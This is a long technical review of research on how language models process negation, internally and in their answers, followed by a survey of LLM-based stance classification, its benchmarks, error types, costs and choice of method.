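The third and fourth columns can differ so much because negation can change the scores a lot without changing which word scores highest. Suppose the affirmative prompt gives "frog" a score of 12 and "dog" a score of 7, and the negated prompt gives them 9 and 8. The ratio of their probabilities is the exponential of the difference between their scores, so adding "not" takes "frog" from 148 times as likely as "dog" to 2.7 times as likely, but the model still answers "frog", which is now wrong.

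The model shifted in the right direction 95% of the time, so its accuracy near 50% does not mean it was guessing. Zhou and colleagues also tested OLMo 2 at several points during its training. Its accuracy on negated prompts fell sharply at first, then rose and levelled off. This suggests that the model learned early to favour words that go with "amphibian", even when "not" came before it.

To find the source of this pull, they disabled attention from a chosen layer to the end of the model, so that each token could draw only on itself and on the marker at the start of the text, which carries no meaning. The last token of a prompt already gives these two positions 64% to 80% of its attention on average, so the change is smaller than it sounds. The best starting layer was always in the second half of the model. Accuracy on affirmative prompts had nearly reached its normal level by that layer,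 so the disabled parts contributed little to that accuracy.

Disabling part of a model cannot add knowledge, so if it makes the right answer the top prediction, the remaining parts must already have supported that answer and the disabled part must have outweighed them. Zhou and colleagues therefore describe two competing mechanisms, one that processes negation and a shortcut that promotes words associated with the negated concept. This resembles an embedding in which wording outweighs polarity.

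The shortcut does not account for every error, because the models still fail on about a third of the negated prompts. The last column also somewhat overstates the gain because it shows the best result across all starting layers on the same prompts. This overstatement matters most for the two Qwen models, which improved by only about eight points.

People show a similar tendency. *What BERT is not* describes a 1983 study of the brain's response to unexpected words. Participants' brains responded to "bird" as an expected ending for both "A robin is a" and "A robin is not a".

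### Suppressing a concept or constructing its opposite

A model cannot answer the amphibian question by adding up what each word suggests. "Amphibian" suggests frogs, and "not" suggests nothing in particular because it can apply to any concept. Zhou and colleagues considered two ways a model could combine the two words. It could promote animals in general and suppress amphibians, or construct a representation of "not an amphibian" that directly promotes mammals and birds.

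They traced the process in Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B.

1. In the early layers, attention carries information about "not" to the position of the negated phrase. By layer 4, a simple classifier can tell almost perfectly from the vector at that position whether the phrase is negated.
2. In the middle layers, attention carries a combined representation of "not" and the phrase to the last position, where the model predicts the next word. In Llama, disabling attention around layer 14 sharply reduces accuracy on negated prompts. Disabling it around layer 17 raises accuracy, so the shortcut seems to act there.
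3. In later layers, the parts of the model that process each position separately turn this representation into particular words. In Llama, one component that is active for things that are not gases promotes "metal" and "silver".

Zhou and colleagues examined what the middle layers contribute by converting the layers' attention outputs directly into scores for words. The outputs promoted "solid" when the negated phrase was "gas", and "inland" when it was "located near the ocean". The researchers then used a separate language model to check the ten most promoted words in each of several middle layers. It found at least one word related to the negated meaning in over 80% of the examples. In over 30%, the most suppressed words included some related to the original concept, such as "Europeans" for "Europe".

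Zhou and colleagues conclude that the models use both construction and suppression, and that construction plays the larger role. Searching dozens of words per example makes a match fairly easy to find, so the gap between the two figures is more informative than either figure alone. The gap may still partly reflect the method, because this kind of search could miss some suppression. When the researchers examined individual components in the later layers, the most suppressed words were mostly impossible to interpret.

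The tests cover only explicit markers such as "not" and "cannot". They don't show how a model handles "unhappy", "seldom" or "nobody".

### Truth and polarity inside the model

If a model represents "not" correctly, its internal vectors should reflect whether a negated sentence is true. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) tests this in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model. The paper takes the model's vectors at the final full stop of true sentences, such as "The Sun is a star", and false ones, such as "The Sun is a planet". Subtracting the average vector of the false sentences from that of the true ones gives an axis, and a new sentence's position along it serves as a truth score. The model reads the sentences without generating an answer.

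An axis fitted on affirmative sentences gave a true affirmative sentence a higher score than a false one 98% of the time. With negated sentences, it did so only 8% of the time, almost completely reversing their order.

A simple explanation is that the affirmative axis mostly measures whether the subject and the description match. "Sun" and "star" match, so "The Sun is not a star" scores high even though it is false. Suppose each vector has one coordinate of size 1 for truth and another of size 1.5 for whether the words match. The affirmative axis is then (1, 1.5), and a statement's score is the dot product of its vector with that axis.

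| Sentence | True? | Words match? | Vector | Score on the affirmative axis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Sun is a star | Yes | Yes | (1, 1.5) | 3.25 |
| The Sun is a planet | No | No | (−1, −1.5) | −3.25 |
| The Sun is not a planet | Yes | No | (1, −1.5) | −1.25 |
| The Sun is not a star | No | Yes | (−1, 1.5) | 1.25 |

The two coordinates always agree in affirmative sentences, so those sentences provide no basis for separating them. In negated sentences they always disagree, and the larger one determines the result. An axis fitted only on negated sentences would be (1, −1.5), and its cosine with the affirmative axis would be about −0.38. The measured cosine in Qwen2.5-1.5B was −0.42.

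Adding the two axes cancels the second coordinate and leaves a general truth direction. In the real model, a true negated sentence scored higher than a false one along this direction 95% of the time. Subtracting one axis from the other leaves what Vicidomini calls the polarity direction, following work by Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler in 2024. A program needs both directions to describe how the model represents truth, and negated examples to distinguish them.

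The polarity direction is also the stronger of the two. Vicidomini looked for the main pattern in the differences between true and false sentences, combining affirmative and negated pairs without marking which pairs were negated. That pattern had a cosine of 0.96 with the polarity direction and only 0.16 with the general truth direction. In this model, the information about truth survives negation, but a larger signal obscures it when researchers measure only affirmative sentences. The polarity result covers only this model, and larger models may arrange the information differently.

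### Questions that contain "not"

Behavioural tests show how often these internal conflicts lead to wrong answers. *Language models are not naysayers* (2023) tested models on completing negated statements of fact without reasoning first. Larger models in the GPT-Neo family were less sensitive to negation than smaller ones, and the smallest, with 125 million parameters, did best. The study attributes this to larger models memorizing more of their training text.

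In *Thunder-NUBench*, Lee and colleagues criticize older tests of negation for often treating it as a minor detail of a broader task. In *Semantic Inversion, Identical Replies*, Kim, Koo and Lim add that a model may answer wrongly because it doesn't know the fact, not because of the negation.

Yoon, Lim and colleagues (October 2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, avoid the second problem by counting only questions that a model first answered correctly. They report results for eight models on questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?" Any other city is an acceptable answer to the second question, but the models often repeated "Madrid". Besides "not", the questions used "n't", "never" and "by no means".

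| Model | Parameters | Changed its answer under negation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 8 billion | 28.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4 billion | 39.1% |
| OLMo 3 7B Instruct | 7 billion | 46.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 12 billion | 47.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | not public | 48.0% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 9 billion | 52.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | not public | 60.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 27 billion | 62.6% |

Larger Gemma models did better than smaller ones, the opposite of the 2023 pattern. Yoon and colleagues do not give a reasoning setting for GPT-5.6 Luna or Claude Sonnet 5 in their description of the evaluation, so it is unclear whether these models could reason before answering.

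The questions are also unusual, since few people would ask what is not the capital of Spain. A model might treat the "not" as a typing error, so these figures are a poor guide to how often a model misreads a "not" that makes sense in context.

Two patterns help explain the repeated answers. The models repeated an answer more often when they had been more confident in it. They also tended to favour one answer to negated questions of each type. If that answer is "Paris", it is correct for the question about Spain but wrong for "What is not the capital of France?" Models were much more likely to repeat their original answer when it was also the one they favoured for negated questions.

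### Two accounts of why the correction fails

Yoon and colleagues traced how Gemma 3 12B and three other open models process negation. Under negation, some parts of the model retrieve less information about the original answer, others keep the answer within the right category, such as cities, and a third group makes the model's usual choices from that category more likely. In one attention head in Gemma, the share of attention on words such as "Spain" fell from 36% to 9% when the model changed its answer, but only from 38% to 17% when it repeated the answer.

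Zhou and colleagues attribute the errors to a separate shortcut that overrides the negation. Yoon and colleagues think the correction itself is often too weak or favours the wrong word. In both accounts, other influences on the output can outweigh the negation. Both could be right, since one study used base models that completed sentences and the other used instruction-trained models that answered questions.

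The two papers disagree more about where the alternative answer comes from. In Zhou and colleagues' account, the model computes the meaning of "not in Asia" and outputs "America". In Yoon and colleagues' account, it may just output a popular member of the category. "America" would fit either explanation. "Solid" for "not a gas" is better evidence that the model constructs the answer from the meaning of the negated phrase, because few alternatives exist and the model produced one of them.

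In Gemma 3 12B, "not" shifts the vector at the end of the prompt in a similar direction regardless of the question's topic. Subtracting that shift at one layer made the model return to the answer it gave without "not" in 42% of cases, compared with 5% without the subtraction. In Llama 3.1 8B, the subtraction had almost no effect at the layer reported (19.7% compared with 19.6%), so a single "not" direction may not be equally important in every model.

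Training can strengthen the correction. Yoon and colleagues amplified the change that negation already made to Gemma's word scores, with more amplification when the original answer was more confident. They then trained the model to reproduce the amplified scores. The share of changed answers rose from 58% to 97% on questions from the same source as the training data, and from 47% to 85% on questions from other sources. The model's average on four general tests fell slightly, from 78.0 to 77.7.

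Ordinary fine-tuning on example answers gave a similar rise, but the model learned to rely on a few stock replies. When its most common reply was also the original answer, it changed its answer in only 19% of cases, down from 34% before training. Counting only changed answers would not have revealed this problem.

### "Incorrect" and "not correct"

*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, July 2026) shows that the form of a negation can matter more than its logical content. The researchers tested 29 models, from one with 270 million parameters to Claude Opus 4.7, on simple inferences. For example, one prompt says that Savir must be at the party and asks whether it is probable that Savir will be there. The researchers turned off the models' reasoning where they could and otherwise kept it to a minimum.

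They negated the same questions with a prefix, as in "Is it incorrect that…?", and with a separate word, as in "Is it not correct that…?" Both forms have the same logically correct answer, but average accuracy was 52.3% with the prefix and 33.6% with "not", and some of the strongest models had the largest drops.

Hasan and colleagues acknowledge that "Is it not correct that…?" is ambiguous. People often use it to ask for agreement, as in "Isn't it correct that…?", and then "yes" means that the statement is correct. That reading reverses which answers count as right. The last column of the table shows roughly what each model would score under it.

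| Model | Prefix | "Not" | "Not", read as a request for agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78.5% | 17.5% | 82.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.1% | 20.8% | 79.2% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 77.6% | 13.7% | 86.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 91.5% | 37.2% | 62.8% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 35.1% | 35.9% | 64.1% |

The first three models do at least as well on the conversational reading as they do with the prefix. They probably understood the question in its everyday sense and lost points for it. Gemma 4 31B seems to have switched between the two readings. Qwen3 0.6B answered "yes" to more than 80% of the questions in either form, so its scores are weak evidence of how it handles negation.

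Unambiguous negation still lowers accuracy somewhat. Across all 29 models, accuracy was 71.0% on questions that began "Is it true that…?" and 58.4% on those that began "Is it false that…?" Many models also tended to give the same answer whatever the question. Only nine scored above 50% both on questions where "yes" was correct and on those where "no" was correct. When Hasan and colleagues left out the negated questions, the number rose only to ten, so negation cannot be the main cause of this bias.

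The same bias could affect an LLM classifier. It chooses from labels given in the prompt, so it does not have to suppress a memorised fact such as "Madrid", but it may still favour "yes" over "no". Asking whether a statement is "false" is safer than asking whether it is "not true", because "false" can be read in only one way.

### Judgements about what someone should not do

*When Prohibitions Become Permissions* (Elkins and Chun, 2026) audits 16 models on 14 ethical dilemmas. In one, a repairman cannot afford surgery for his daughter and could rob a store. Each model had to agree or disagree with the statement that he should rob it and, separately, with the statement that he should not. Agreeing with the first or disagreeing with the second counts as endorsing the robbery, so a consistent model should endorse it equally often in both versions. Two further versions of the statement combine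 the robbery with its purpose.

| Statement | Open models, 1 to 4 billion parameters | US commercial models | Chinese commercial models |
|---|---|---|---|
| He should rob the store | 24% | 25% | 37% |
| He should not rob the store | 77% | 34% | 21% |
| He should save his daughter even if he must rob the store | 31% | 32% | 39% |
| He should not save his daughter if he must rob the store | 100% | 57% | 44% |

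The percentages are average endorsement rates across all the dilemmas, of which the robbery is one example. Elkins and Chun conclude that the open models endorse prohibited actions 77% of the time, but the raw answers suggest a less alarming interpretation. These models disagreed with "should" 76% of the time and with "should not" 77% of the time, so on average the word "not" made almost no difference. A model could produce this result without favouring robbery, either by overlooking "not" and opposing the robbery both times or by tending to disagree with everything.

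The commercial models did much better on simple negation. The US group was nearly consistent, disagreeing with "should" 75% of the time and agreeing with "should not" 66% of the time, a difference of nine points. By Elkins and Chun's definition, a consistent model's figure should not change at all. The Chinese group's figure changed more than the US group's, falling 16 points from 37% to 21%, although Elkins and Chun say it was the only group to move in the correct direction.

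The audit also measured opinions about someone else's decision, so it does not show how often a model told not to approve a loan would approve it.

### Reasoning before answering

Reasoning seems to reduce these inconsistencies, though not everywhere. In the audit, a version of Grok 4.1 with reasoning was 52% less sensitive to negated wording than the version without it. In *Syntactic Framing Fragility*, a companion audit of 23 models, Elkins and Chun (2026) told every model to think through the ethical considerations first, then measured the gap between its highest and lowest endorsement rates across the four versions of a dilemma.

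Even with that instruction, the gap was 100 percentage points in all seven subject areas for OLMo 3 7B. Gemini 3 Flash had no gap in the six areas with a reported score. Claude Sonnet 4.5's gap ranged from zero on medical and legal dilemmas to 100 points on financial ones. Turning on Grok's reasoning mode reduced the gap from 50 points to 5 on legal dilemmas and from 100 to 62 on financial ones, but increased it from zero to 57 on dilemmas about war.

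Results differ so much between models, and between subjects for the same model, that a result for a small open model is a poor guide to a frontier one. The newest models in these tests are GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, and the detailed studies of internal mechanisms used open models with at most 12 billion parameters. Larger models may have the same competing processes, but the balance between them could be very different, especially when the model can check its first answer before giving it.

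## How well language models classify stance

The best language models now rarely mistake support for opposition. In a test published in October 2026 on Chinese online conversations, GPT-5.6 did so in 35 of 2,584 cases. It still chose the wrong label for about a quarter of the comments, mostly because it disagreed with the human annotators about whether a comment took a side.

### What a stance prompt adds

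Unlike a cosine score, a stance prompt names the target, defines the labels and allows the answer that the text takes no side.

*Tutorials on Stance Detection using Pre-trained Language Models* (2023) shows why the prompt should name the target. Its sample tweet says that a life is a life, whether two weeks or 20 years old, but never mentions abortion. The prompt names the target as "Legalization of Abortion", so the model can connect the tweet to that debate. If the tweet doesn't indicate the writer's position, the model should answer "neutral-or-unclear".

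Having a target also distinguishes stance from sentiment. *Fine-Tuned 'Small' LLMs (Still) Significantly Outperform Zero-Shot Generative AI Models* (2024) gives the example of someone who is happy that voters removed a government. A text such as "So happy we finally voted this government out!" has positive sentiment but expresses a negative stance toward the government.

| Question | Right answer |
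|---|---|
| Sentiment | Positive |
| Stance towards the outgoing government | Against |
| Stance towards the election result | In favour |
| Stance towards a carbon tax | Neutral |

Using the sentiment label to measure support for the government would give the opposite of the correct answer. An ordinary embedding of this text would be the same in all four rows.

Cosine similarity alone can produce a stance label. *OpenStance* (2022) includes a baseline that compares a text's embedding with those of label sentences such as "it supports the topic", then picks the label with the highest cosine similarity. But the sentences for "supports" and "opposes" differ by one word, so their embeddings, like those of other opposite claims, are likely to be close together.

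### Three datasets and one measure

The table describes three widely used or recent stance datasets. The sizes come from *Zero-Shot Conversational Stance Detection* (Ding, He and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the third dataset.

| Dataset | Texts | Targets | Labeled examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemEval-2016 Task 6 | English tweets | 6 | 4,870 |
| VAST (2020) | English online comments | 5,634 | 18,545 |
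| ZS-CSD (2025) | Chinese conversations on Weibo | 280 | 17,063 |

SemEval-2016 has so few targets that a model can learn the vocabulary of each side. VAST has thousands of targets, and some in its test set never appear in its training set. In ZS-CSD, none of the test targets appear in training, and more than half of all targets are full claims rather than names or noun phrases. The model also has to judge the last comment in a conversation, where the stance of a reply such as "Exactly" depends on the earlier comments.

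Early results with prompted models were uneven. On SemEval-2016, *Chain of Stance* (2024) reports an average score of 76.4 for a Mistral model prompted with the paper's method, compared with 50.5 for JointCL, a trained system from 2022. On VAST comments about unfamiliar targets, *Stanceformer* (2024) reports 71.2 for GPT-3.5 but 39.0 and 43.9 for two Llama 2 models, which did especially badly on neutral comments.

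Most of these studies use macro-F1. For each label, F1 is

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

where TP is the number of texts that correctly received the label, FP the number that wrongly received it and FN the number that should have received it but did not. Macro-F1 is the average over the labels, so a rare label counts as much as a common one.

Scores on the same dataset can be hard to compare. *Finding Common Ground* (Heller, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) used a VAST test set with only two neutral comments among about 675. Llama 3 70B got neither right, so its F1 for neutral was zero. That lowered its macro-F1 to 0.46, although its average F1 for the other two labels was about 0.69.

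### Prompted and fine-tuned models

Li and colleagues tested four general language models and Jev, a model that TypeSafe AI designed to choose between fixed options. For comparison, they fine-tuned two small Qwen2.5 models on each dataset's training examples.

| Model | VAST, macro-F1 | ZS-CSD, macro-F1 | Cost per 1,000 VAST comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 78.1% | 73.6% | $1.30 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 74.5% | 72.4% | $1.57 |
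| Jev | 77.9% | 58.4% | $0.02 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 74.0% | 56.9% | $0.07 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 73.8% | 53.2% | $0.03 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, fine-tuned | 74.5% | 56.1% | not reported |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 79.9% | 60.9% | not reported |

The fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model has the highest score on VAST, but its lead over GPT-5.6 is small and comes from a single training run. Some of the test targets also appear in the training data, which gave it an advantage. Jev matches GPT-5.6 on this dataset at about a fiftieth of the cost.

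On ZS-CSD, GPT-5.6 beats the fine-tuned model by almost 13 points. The targets are all new to the fine-tuned model and the conversations require more interpretation, so we cannot tell how much each contributes to the gap. The result also doesn't show that prompting is better than fine-tuning in general, because GPT-5.6 is a newer and far more expensive model. When Ding and colleagues prompted Qwen2.5-14B on the same test set in 2025, it scored 42.8%. The fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B is half that size and scored 18 points higher, although the prompts were different.

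Results on this dataset have improved quickly. The best system that Ding and colleagues tested, which they had designed for the task, reached only 43.8%.

The scores may understate what these models can do. Li and colleagues turned off reasoning in all four general models and gave no worked examples. They also sent GPT-5.6 up to 100 records per request and Claude Sonnet 5 up to 25, while the other models received one at a time. Batching could confuse a model or help it by showing other comments from the same debate, but the researchers did not measure either effect.

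*Open-Weight LLMs Are Often Competitive with Commercial APIs for Political Science* (Hilbig, 2026) measured the effect of batching by giving five open models ten items per prompt. Each model's F1 on its usable answers changed by an average of between −0.023 and +0.010. Answers in the wrong format were a larger problem. In a separate check, gpt-5.5 returned unusable output for 68% of the items in a task about protests, and for 16% of SemEval stance items when each prompt held 20. Li and colleagues, however, eventually got valid answers from GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5 for every record.

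### Wrong side or no side

The kinds of error on ZS-CSD differ more between models than the overall scores do.

| Model | Favour confused with against | Neutral confused with either side | Labels correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 35 | 620 | 74.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 101 | 609 | 72.5% |
| Jev | 373 | 702 | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 275 | 803 | 58.3% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 462 | 711 | 54.6% |

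GPT-5.6 confuses the two sides less than a tenth as often as Jev, but it makes almost as many errors involving the neutral label, which account for 95% of its mistakes.

When someone counts comments for and against a new law, mislabelling a "favour" comment as "against" changes the margin by two, while mislabelling it as "neutral" changes it by one. Errors in opposite directions cancel out, but the error counts combine both directions, so they do not show whether GPT-5.6 labelled too many comments as opinions or too few.

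On VAST, GPT-5.6 did best on the neutral label, with an F1 of 82%, compared with 59% for the same label on ZS-CSD. The label may cover different things in the two datasets. Li and colleagues' definition includes texts that are unrelated to the target, only report information, or are too ambiguous to judge. A comment on another subject is much easier to recognise as neutral than a sharp reply in an argument when it is unclear whether the reply is about the target.

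### Embeddings with a trained classifier

A small classifier trained on embeddings is a fairer comparison for a prompted model than raw cosine similarity is. Like the projections learned from votes, the classifier can learn from labels to give less weight to wording. There is very little direct evidence on how the classifier and the prompted model compare, and it is old.

*GPT-4 as an X data annotator* (Liyanage, Gokani and Mago, 2024) provides the closest comparison. Three postgraduate students labeled 750 tweets about legal abortion, and the researchers kept the 355 on which all three agreed, using 284 for training and 71 for testing. Their best classifier, a small neural network on OpenAI's ada embeddings, reached a macro-F1 of 0.88, compared with 0.79 for the best of eight fine-tuned language models.

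GPT-4's labels for the training tweets matched the human labels 75% of the time when the prompt contained only instructions, and 86% of the time when it also included six examples. Without examples, GPT-4 mislabeled 46% of the tweets that supported legal abortion.

The safest reading of these results is that embeddings and GPT-4 performed about equally well on one topic, with easy tweets and a model from 2023. Their scores of 0.88 and 0.86 are not directly comparable, because the first is a macro-F1 on the test tweets and the second is a share of the training tweets. With 71 test tweets, a result near 88% has a margin of error of about eight points either way. The researchers also tried 26 models on the same test set, and the best score of 26 is usually partly luck. Other classifiers using the same ada embeddings scored between 0.67 and 0.81.

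Indirect comparisons give a similar result. On P-Stance, the collection of political tweets that Sun and colleagues used, OpenAI's embeddings scored 83.7%. In *Are Stereotypes Leading LLMs' Zero-Shot Stance Detection?* (2025), Dubreuil, Gourru and colleagues prompted older language models on tweets from the same collection and got F1 scores of up to 0.80. The samples and scoring rules differ, and the prompted models had no labeled examples to learn from.

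For VAST examples with unfamiliar targets, *Towards Transparent Stance Detection* (2025) reports a score of 85.6 for a system that uses NV-Embed-v2 embeddings and 79.6 for the same system with Sentence-BERT, so the choice of embedding model can matter a lot. The higher score exceeds GPT-5.6's result on the whole test set. But the embeddings are one component of a larger method, so this isn't evidence that a simple classifier on embeddings would do as well.

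Old comparisons are a poor guide to current prompted models. In *Fine-Tuned 'Small' LLMs (Still) Significantly Outperform Zero-Shot Generative AI Models*, GPT-4 scored between 0.51 and 0.68, depending on the measure, on tweets about Brett Kavanaugh's nomination to the US Supreme Court. A classifier that used only word counts scored about 0.94. Two years later, Hilbig found an F1 of 0.95 for gpt-5.5 on tweets from the same source. Although the prompts were different, the 2024 result is now weak evidence that language models cannot do this task. None of these studies compared a classifier on current embeddings with a current language model on the same stance data, which is the experiment needed to answer the question.

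### Arabic tweets and debating claims

In the StanceEval 2026 competition, teams classified Arabic tweets about targets that were missing from the training data. One track covered women driving, which is related to a training target, women's empowerment. The other covered electric cars and a change to a three-term school year. *StanceEval 2026* (Albalawi, Albadi and colleagues, 2026) ranked the systems by their average F1 for the favour and against labels, leaving out the no-stance label.

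| System | Women driving | Electric cars and school terms |
|---|---|---|
| Best fine-tuned encoder among the organisers' baselines | 0.66 | 0.72 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, prompted without examples | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Winning system | 0.90 | 0.94 |

Systems built around large language models took the top places in both tracks. One team tried more than forty configurations and found that language models given a few examples consistently did better than fine-tuned encoders.

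The ranking doesn't show how poorly some systems classified tweets labelled "none". The organisers also published the average F1 over all three labels, so we can work out the score for "none" by multiplying that average by three and subtracting twice the two-label average. For the winner on women driving, this gives 3 × 0.665 − 2 × 0.899, or about 0.20. This is very low, though the figure is rough because only about 34 of the 352 tweets had this label. The winner of the other track scored about 0.76. Albalawi and colleagues found that many systems assigned a side to headlines and factual reports, partly because the ranking didn't penalise this enough.

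Some teams also used information that would not be available in ordinary use. The winning team on the topic of women driving used its leaderboard scores to work out which kinds of error it was making, then adjusted its predictions. Another team matched its predictions to the published number of tweets with each label. The winning scores are therefore better evidence of what is possible on this test than of the accuracy to expect on new tweets.

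Scores are often higher when there is no neutral option. Heller and colleagues tested older models on a dataset of 1,355 claims from Wikipedia that each support or oppose a debating motion. Llama 3 70B got 93.4% right and GPT-4 got 89.0%, compared with 84.9% for the system that the dataset's creators had trained on this dataset. The models also labeled the sentiment of the same claims. Llama 3 70B was the best of six models at stance and the worst at sentiment, with 68.0%, which is further evidence that these are different tasks.

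In Hilbig's benchmark, the best models also scored higher on the two stance datasets with two labels (0.95 and 0.91) than on the three that included a neutral option (0.80, 0.77 and 0.57). The datasets differ in other ways too, and Hilbig used a different version of F1 for each group, so the neutral label may not explain the whole gap.

### Stereotypes about the writer

A model might guess a writer's opinion from how the text sounds rather than what it says. To look for this, Dubreuil and colleagues grouped posts by reading difficulty, using a formula based on the length of sentences and the number of syllables per word. They then compared how often a model recognised the same stance in each group. For opposition to marijuana in simply written posts, the gap is

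gap = P("against" | against, simple) − P("against" | against, not simple)

where each term is the share of posts opposing marijuana that the model labels correctly. A gap of zero would be fair by this measure. For Mistral 7B, it reached about −0.4, meaning that the model recognised opposition 40 percentage points less often when the post was easy to read. Several models also tended to treat complex posts as supportive of Barack Obama.

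Dialect had a smaller effect than reading difficulty. On tweets that a program had classified as African American or Standard American English, the average gap was 0.04 to 0.09, compared with 0.07 to 0.20 for reading difficulty.

These gaps do not prove that the models rely on a stereotype, because simple posts against marijuana may contain fewer explicit arguments, which would make them harder for anyone to classify. A stronger test would be to classify the same posts rewritten in simpler and more complex language. Whatever the cause, a survey based on these labels would undercount opposition among people who write simply. The study tested GPT-3.5 and four small open models, so the size of the problem in current models is unknown. Dubreuil and colleagues suggest calibrating the predictions or designing prompts for fairness. Anyone with a labeled sample can also compare error rates between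 groups of writers before using the results.

### Complicated targets

In Li and colleagues' test, all three models scored lower on full claims than on noun phrases. Scores fell from 78.0% to 70.7% for GPT-5.6, from 76.2% to 70.1% for Claude Sonnet 5 and from 60.8% to 48.6% for Qwen3.8-Flash. Negation may be part of the reason, but Li and colleagues did not report results for negated claims separately. The test also has only 28 claims and 17 noun phrases, so some of the difference could come from their topics rather than their form.

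Language models still make errors with "not", so the target should avoid the word where possible. A user can also classify each text twice, once with the target "repealing the carbon tax" and once with "keeping the carbon tax". The two answers should be opposite or both neutral. If they are not, a person should read the text.

Sometimes no target is given, and the model has to find what a post is about before judging its stance. *Zero-Shot Stance Detection in the Wild* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Chinese social media posts. A fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model scored 79.3% on stance, compared with 74.5% for prompted GPT-4o and 67.5% for fine-tuned BERT. These scores probably overstate accuracy on ordinary posts, because the dataset includes only posts on which at least two of three small language models had agreed, and the scores cover only cases where a model had found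 the target.

### Unstated opinions

People often argue for or against something without naming it. In StanceEval, some tweets opposing electric cars discussed the power grid or the price of a new battery. Others used mock congratulations to attack a policy, and models trained to recognise sentiment treated the praise as sincere. Albalawi and colleagues made these observations by examining the systems' outputs, rather than by counting cases systematically.

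Ding and colleagues counted the causes of 300 sampled errors on ZS-CSD, where one error could have several causes. The model failed to use the exchange between the speakers in 61% of the errors, misunderstood the target in 48%, inferred too much from weak clues in 29% and missed sarcasm in 21%.

That last figure suggests that a model told only to look for hidden opinions may find them in neutral texts. Supplying missing background is a better remedy. One StanceEval team placed a short factual description of the target before each tweet and came fourth on the unfamiliar targets. The team also used the published label totals, so it is hard to say how much the descriptions contributed.

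### Sensitivity to the prompt

In the abortion study, including six examples in the prompt raised GPT-4's agreement with the human labels by almost 12 points. Prompts can also differ in how much they explain. *Prompting and Fine-Tuning Open-Sourced Large Language Models for Stance Classification* (2023) used seven kinds of prompt. The simplest gave only an instruction, while others added information such as a definition of stance or the context of the text.

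No single kind of prompt works best everywhere. *Navigating the Prompt Space* (2026) found that results varied with the prompt, the task and the model in classifying the topics of US bills and the content of survey answers. For stance, *MoPrO-SD* (2026) splits the prompt into six parts and revises them one at a time, using examples the model got wrong. The revised prompts did better than a human-written prompt for many combinations of model and dataset.

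Researchers should test the prompt on labeled texts from the actual task. Hilbig recommends 100 to 300 texts. If a model gets 80% of 200 texts right, the margin of error is about 5.5 percentage points either way. That is precise enough to reject a bad prompt but often not to choose between two good ones. Researchers should also measure the final accuracy on texts they didn't use to choose the prompt, or the estimate will be too high.

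### Test answers in the training data

SemEval-2016 has been public for ten years and VAST for six, so current models may have seen the texts and their labels during training. Hilbig acknowledges that his benchmark cannot rule this out, and the same applies to most of the scores above.

Exposure to the test data is unlikely to explain all of the progress. A model that had memorized VAST should score well above 78%. The StanceEval test tweets were labeled for a dataset released in 2026, and the leading systems still did well on them, even allowing for the teams that exploited the leaderboard. But exposure could easily account for a few points, and many of the differences between models are no larger than that. Testing on new, privately labeled texts avoids the problem.

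### When human annotators disagree

A model cannot match every annotator when the annotators disagree. SemEval-2016 includes tweets on which only slightly more than 60% of annotators chose the majority label. In the abortion study, all three annotators agreed on two-thirds of the 533 tweets that none of them had marked as uncertain. Liyanage and colleagues tested only on the tweets with full agreement, which removed the hardest cases.

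*Political Narratives in the 2024 Moldovan Presidential Election* (2026) reports that two annotators agreed on 84.6% of stance labels before settling their differences, and that a prompted language model matched the final labels 81.0% of the time. These percentages aren't directly comparable, because the first measures how often the annotators agreed with each other. If the final label was always one of the annotators' two choices, then exactly one annotator matched it in each of the 15.4% of cases where they disagreed. On average, an annotator therefore matched the final labels 84.6% + 7.7%, or about 92% of the time. That is about 11 points better than the model, though the annotators had an advantage because they helped decide the final labels.

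For ZS-CSD, Ding and colleagues report agreement as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. The annotators' kappa was 0.83. If the three labels were equally common, pₑ would be one-third and the annotators would have agreed on about 89% of the comments. GPT-5.6 matched the final labels on 75%, so human disagreement does not explain most of its errors. It may still have erred more often on comments the annotators disagreed about, which would make those errors less serious.

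### Which method to use

A prompted model is the best choice when targets change often, labeled examples are scarce or the meaning depends on a conversation. On new targets in ZS-CSD, the 7-billion-parameter model scored well below GPT-5.6 even after fine-tuning on almost 12,000 examples. Prompting can also be used for confidential texts, because some models run on a laptop. Across Hilbig's 34 classification tasks, the best single laptop model averaged an F1 of 0.648, compared with 0.668 for the best commercial one.

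Fine-tuning a small model makes more sense when thousands of labeled texts already exist and new texts will resemble them, as on VAST. Researchers can also keep their own model unchanged for years, whereas a company may alter or withdraw a commercial model during a study. But if the label definitions change, researchers have to relabel the data and retrain the model, whereas with a prompted model they only have to change a sentence in the prompt.

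A classifier on embeddings suits a very large collection with one fixed target and at least a few hundred labeled texts. At the VAST rates, labeling ten million comments would cost about $13,000 with GPT-5.6 and $250 with Jev. If a search engine already stores the comments' embeddings, running a small classifier over them costs almost nothing. But a classifier trained on stance toward abortion has not learned to classify stance toward electric cars, and the embeddings do not include earlier turns of a conversation unless someone embedded those too.

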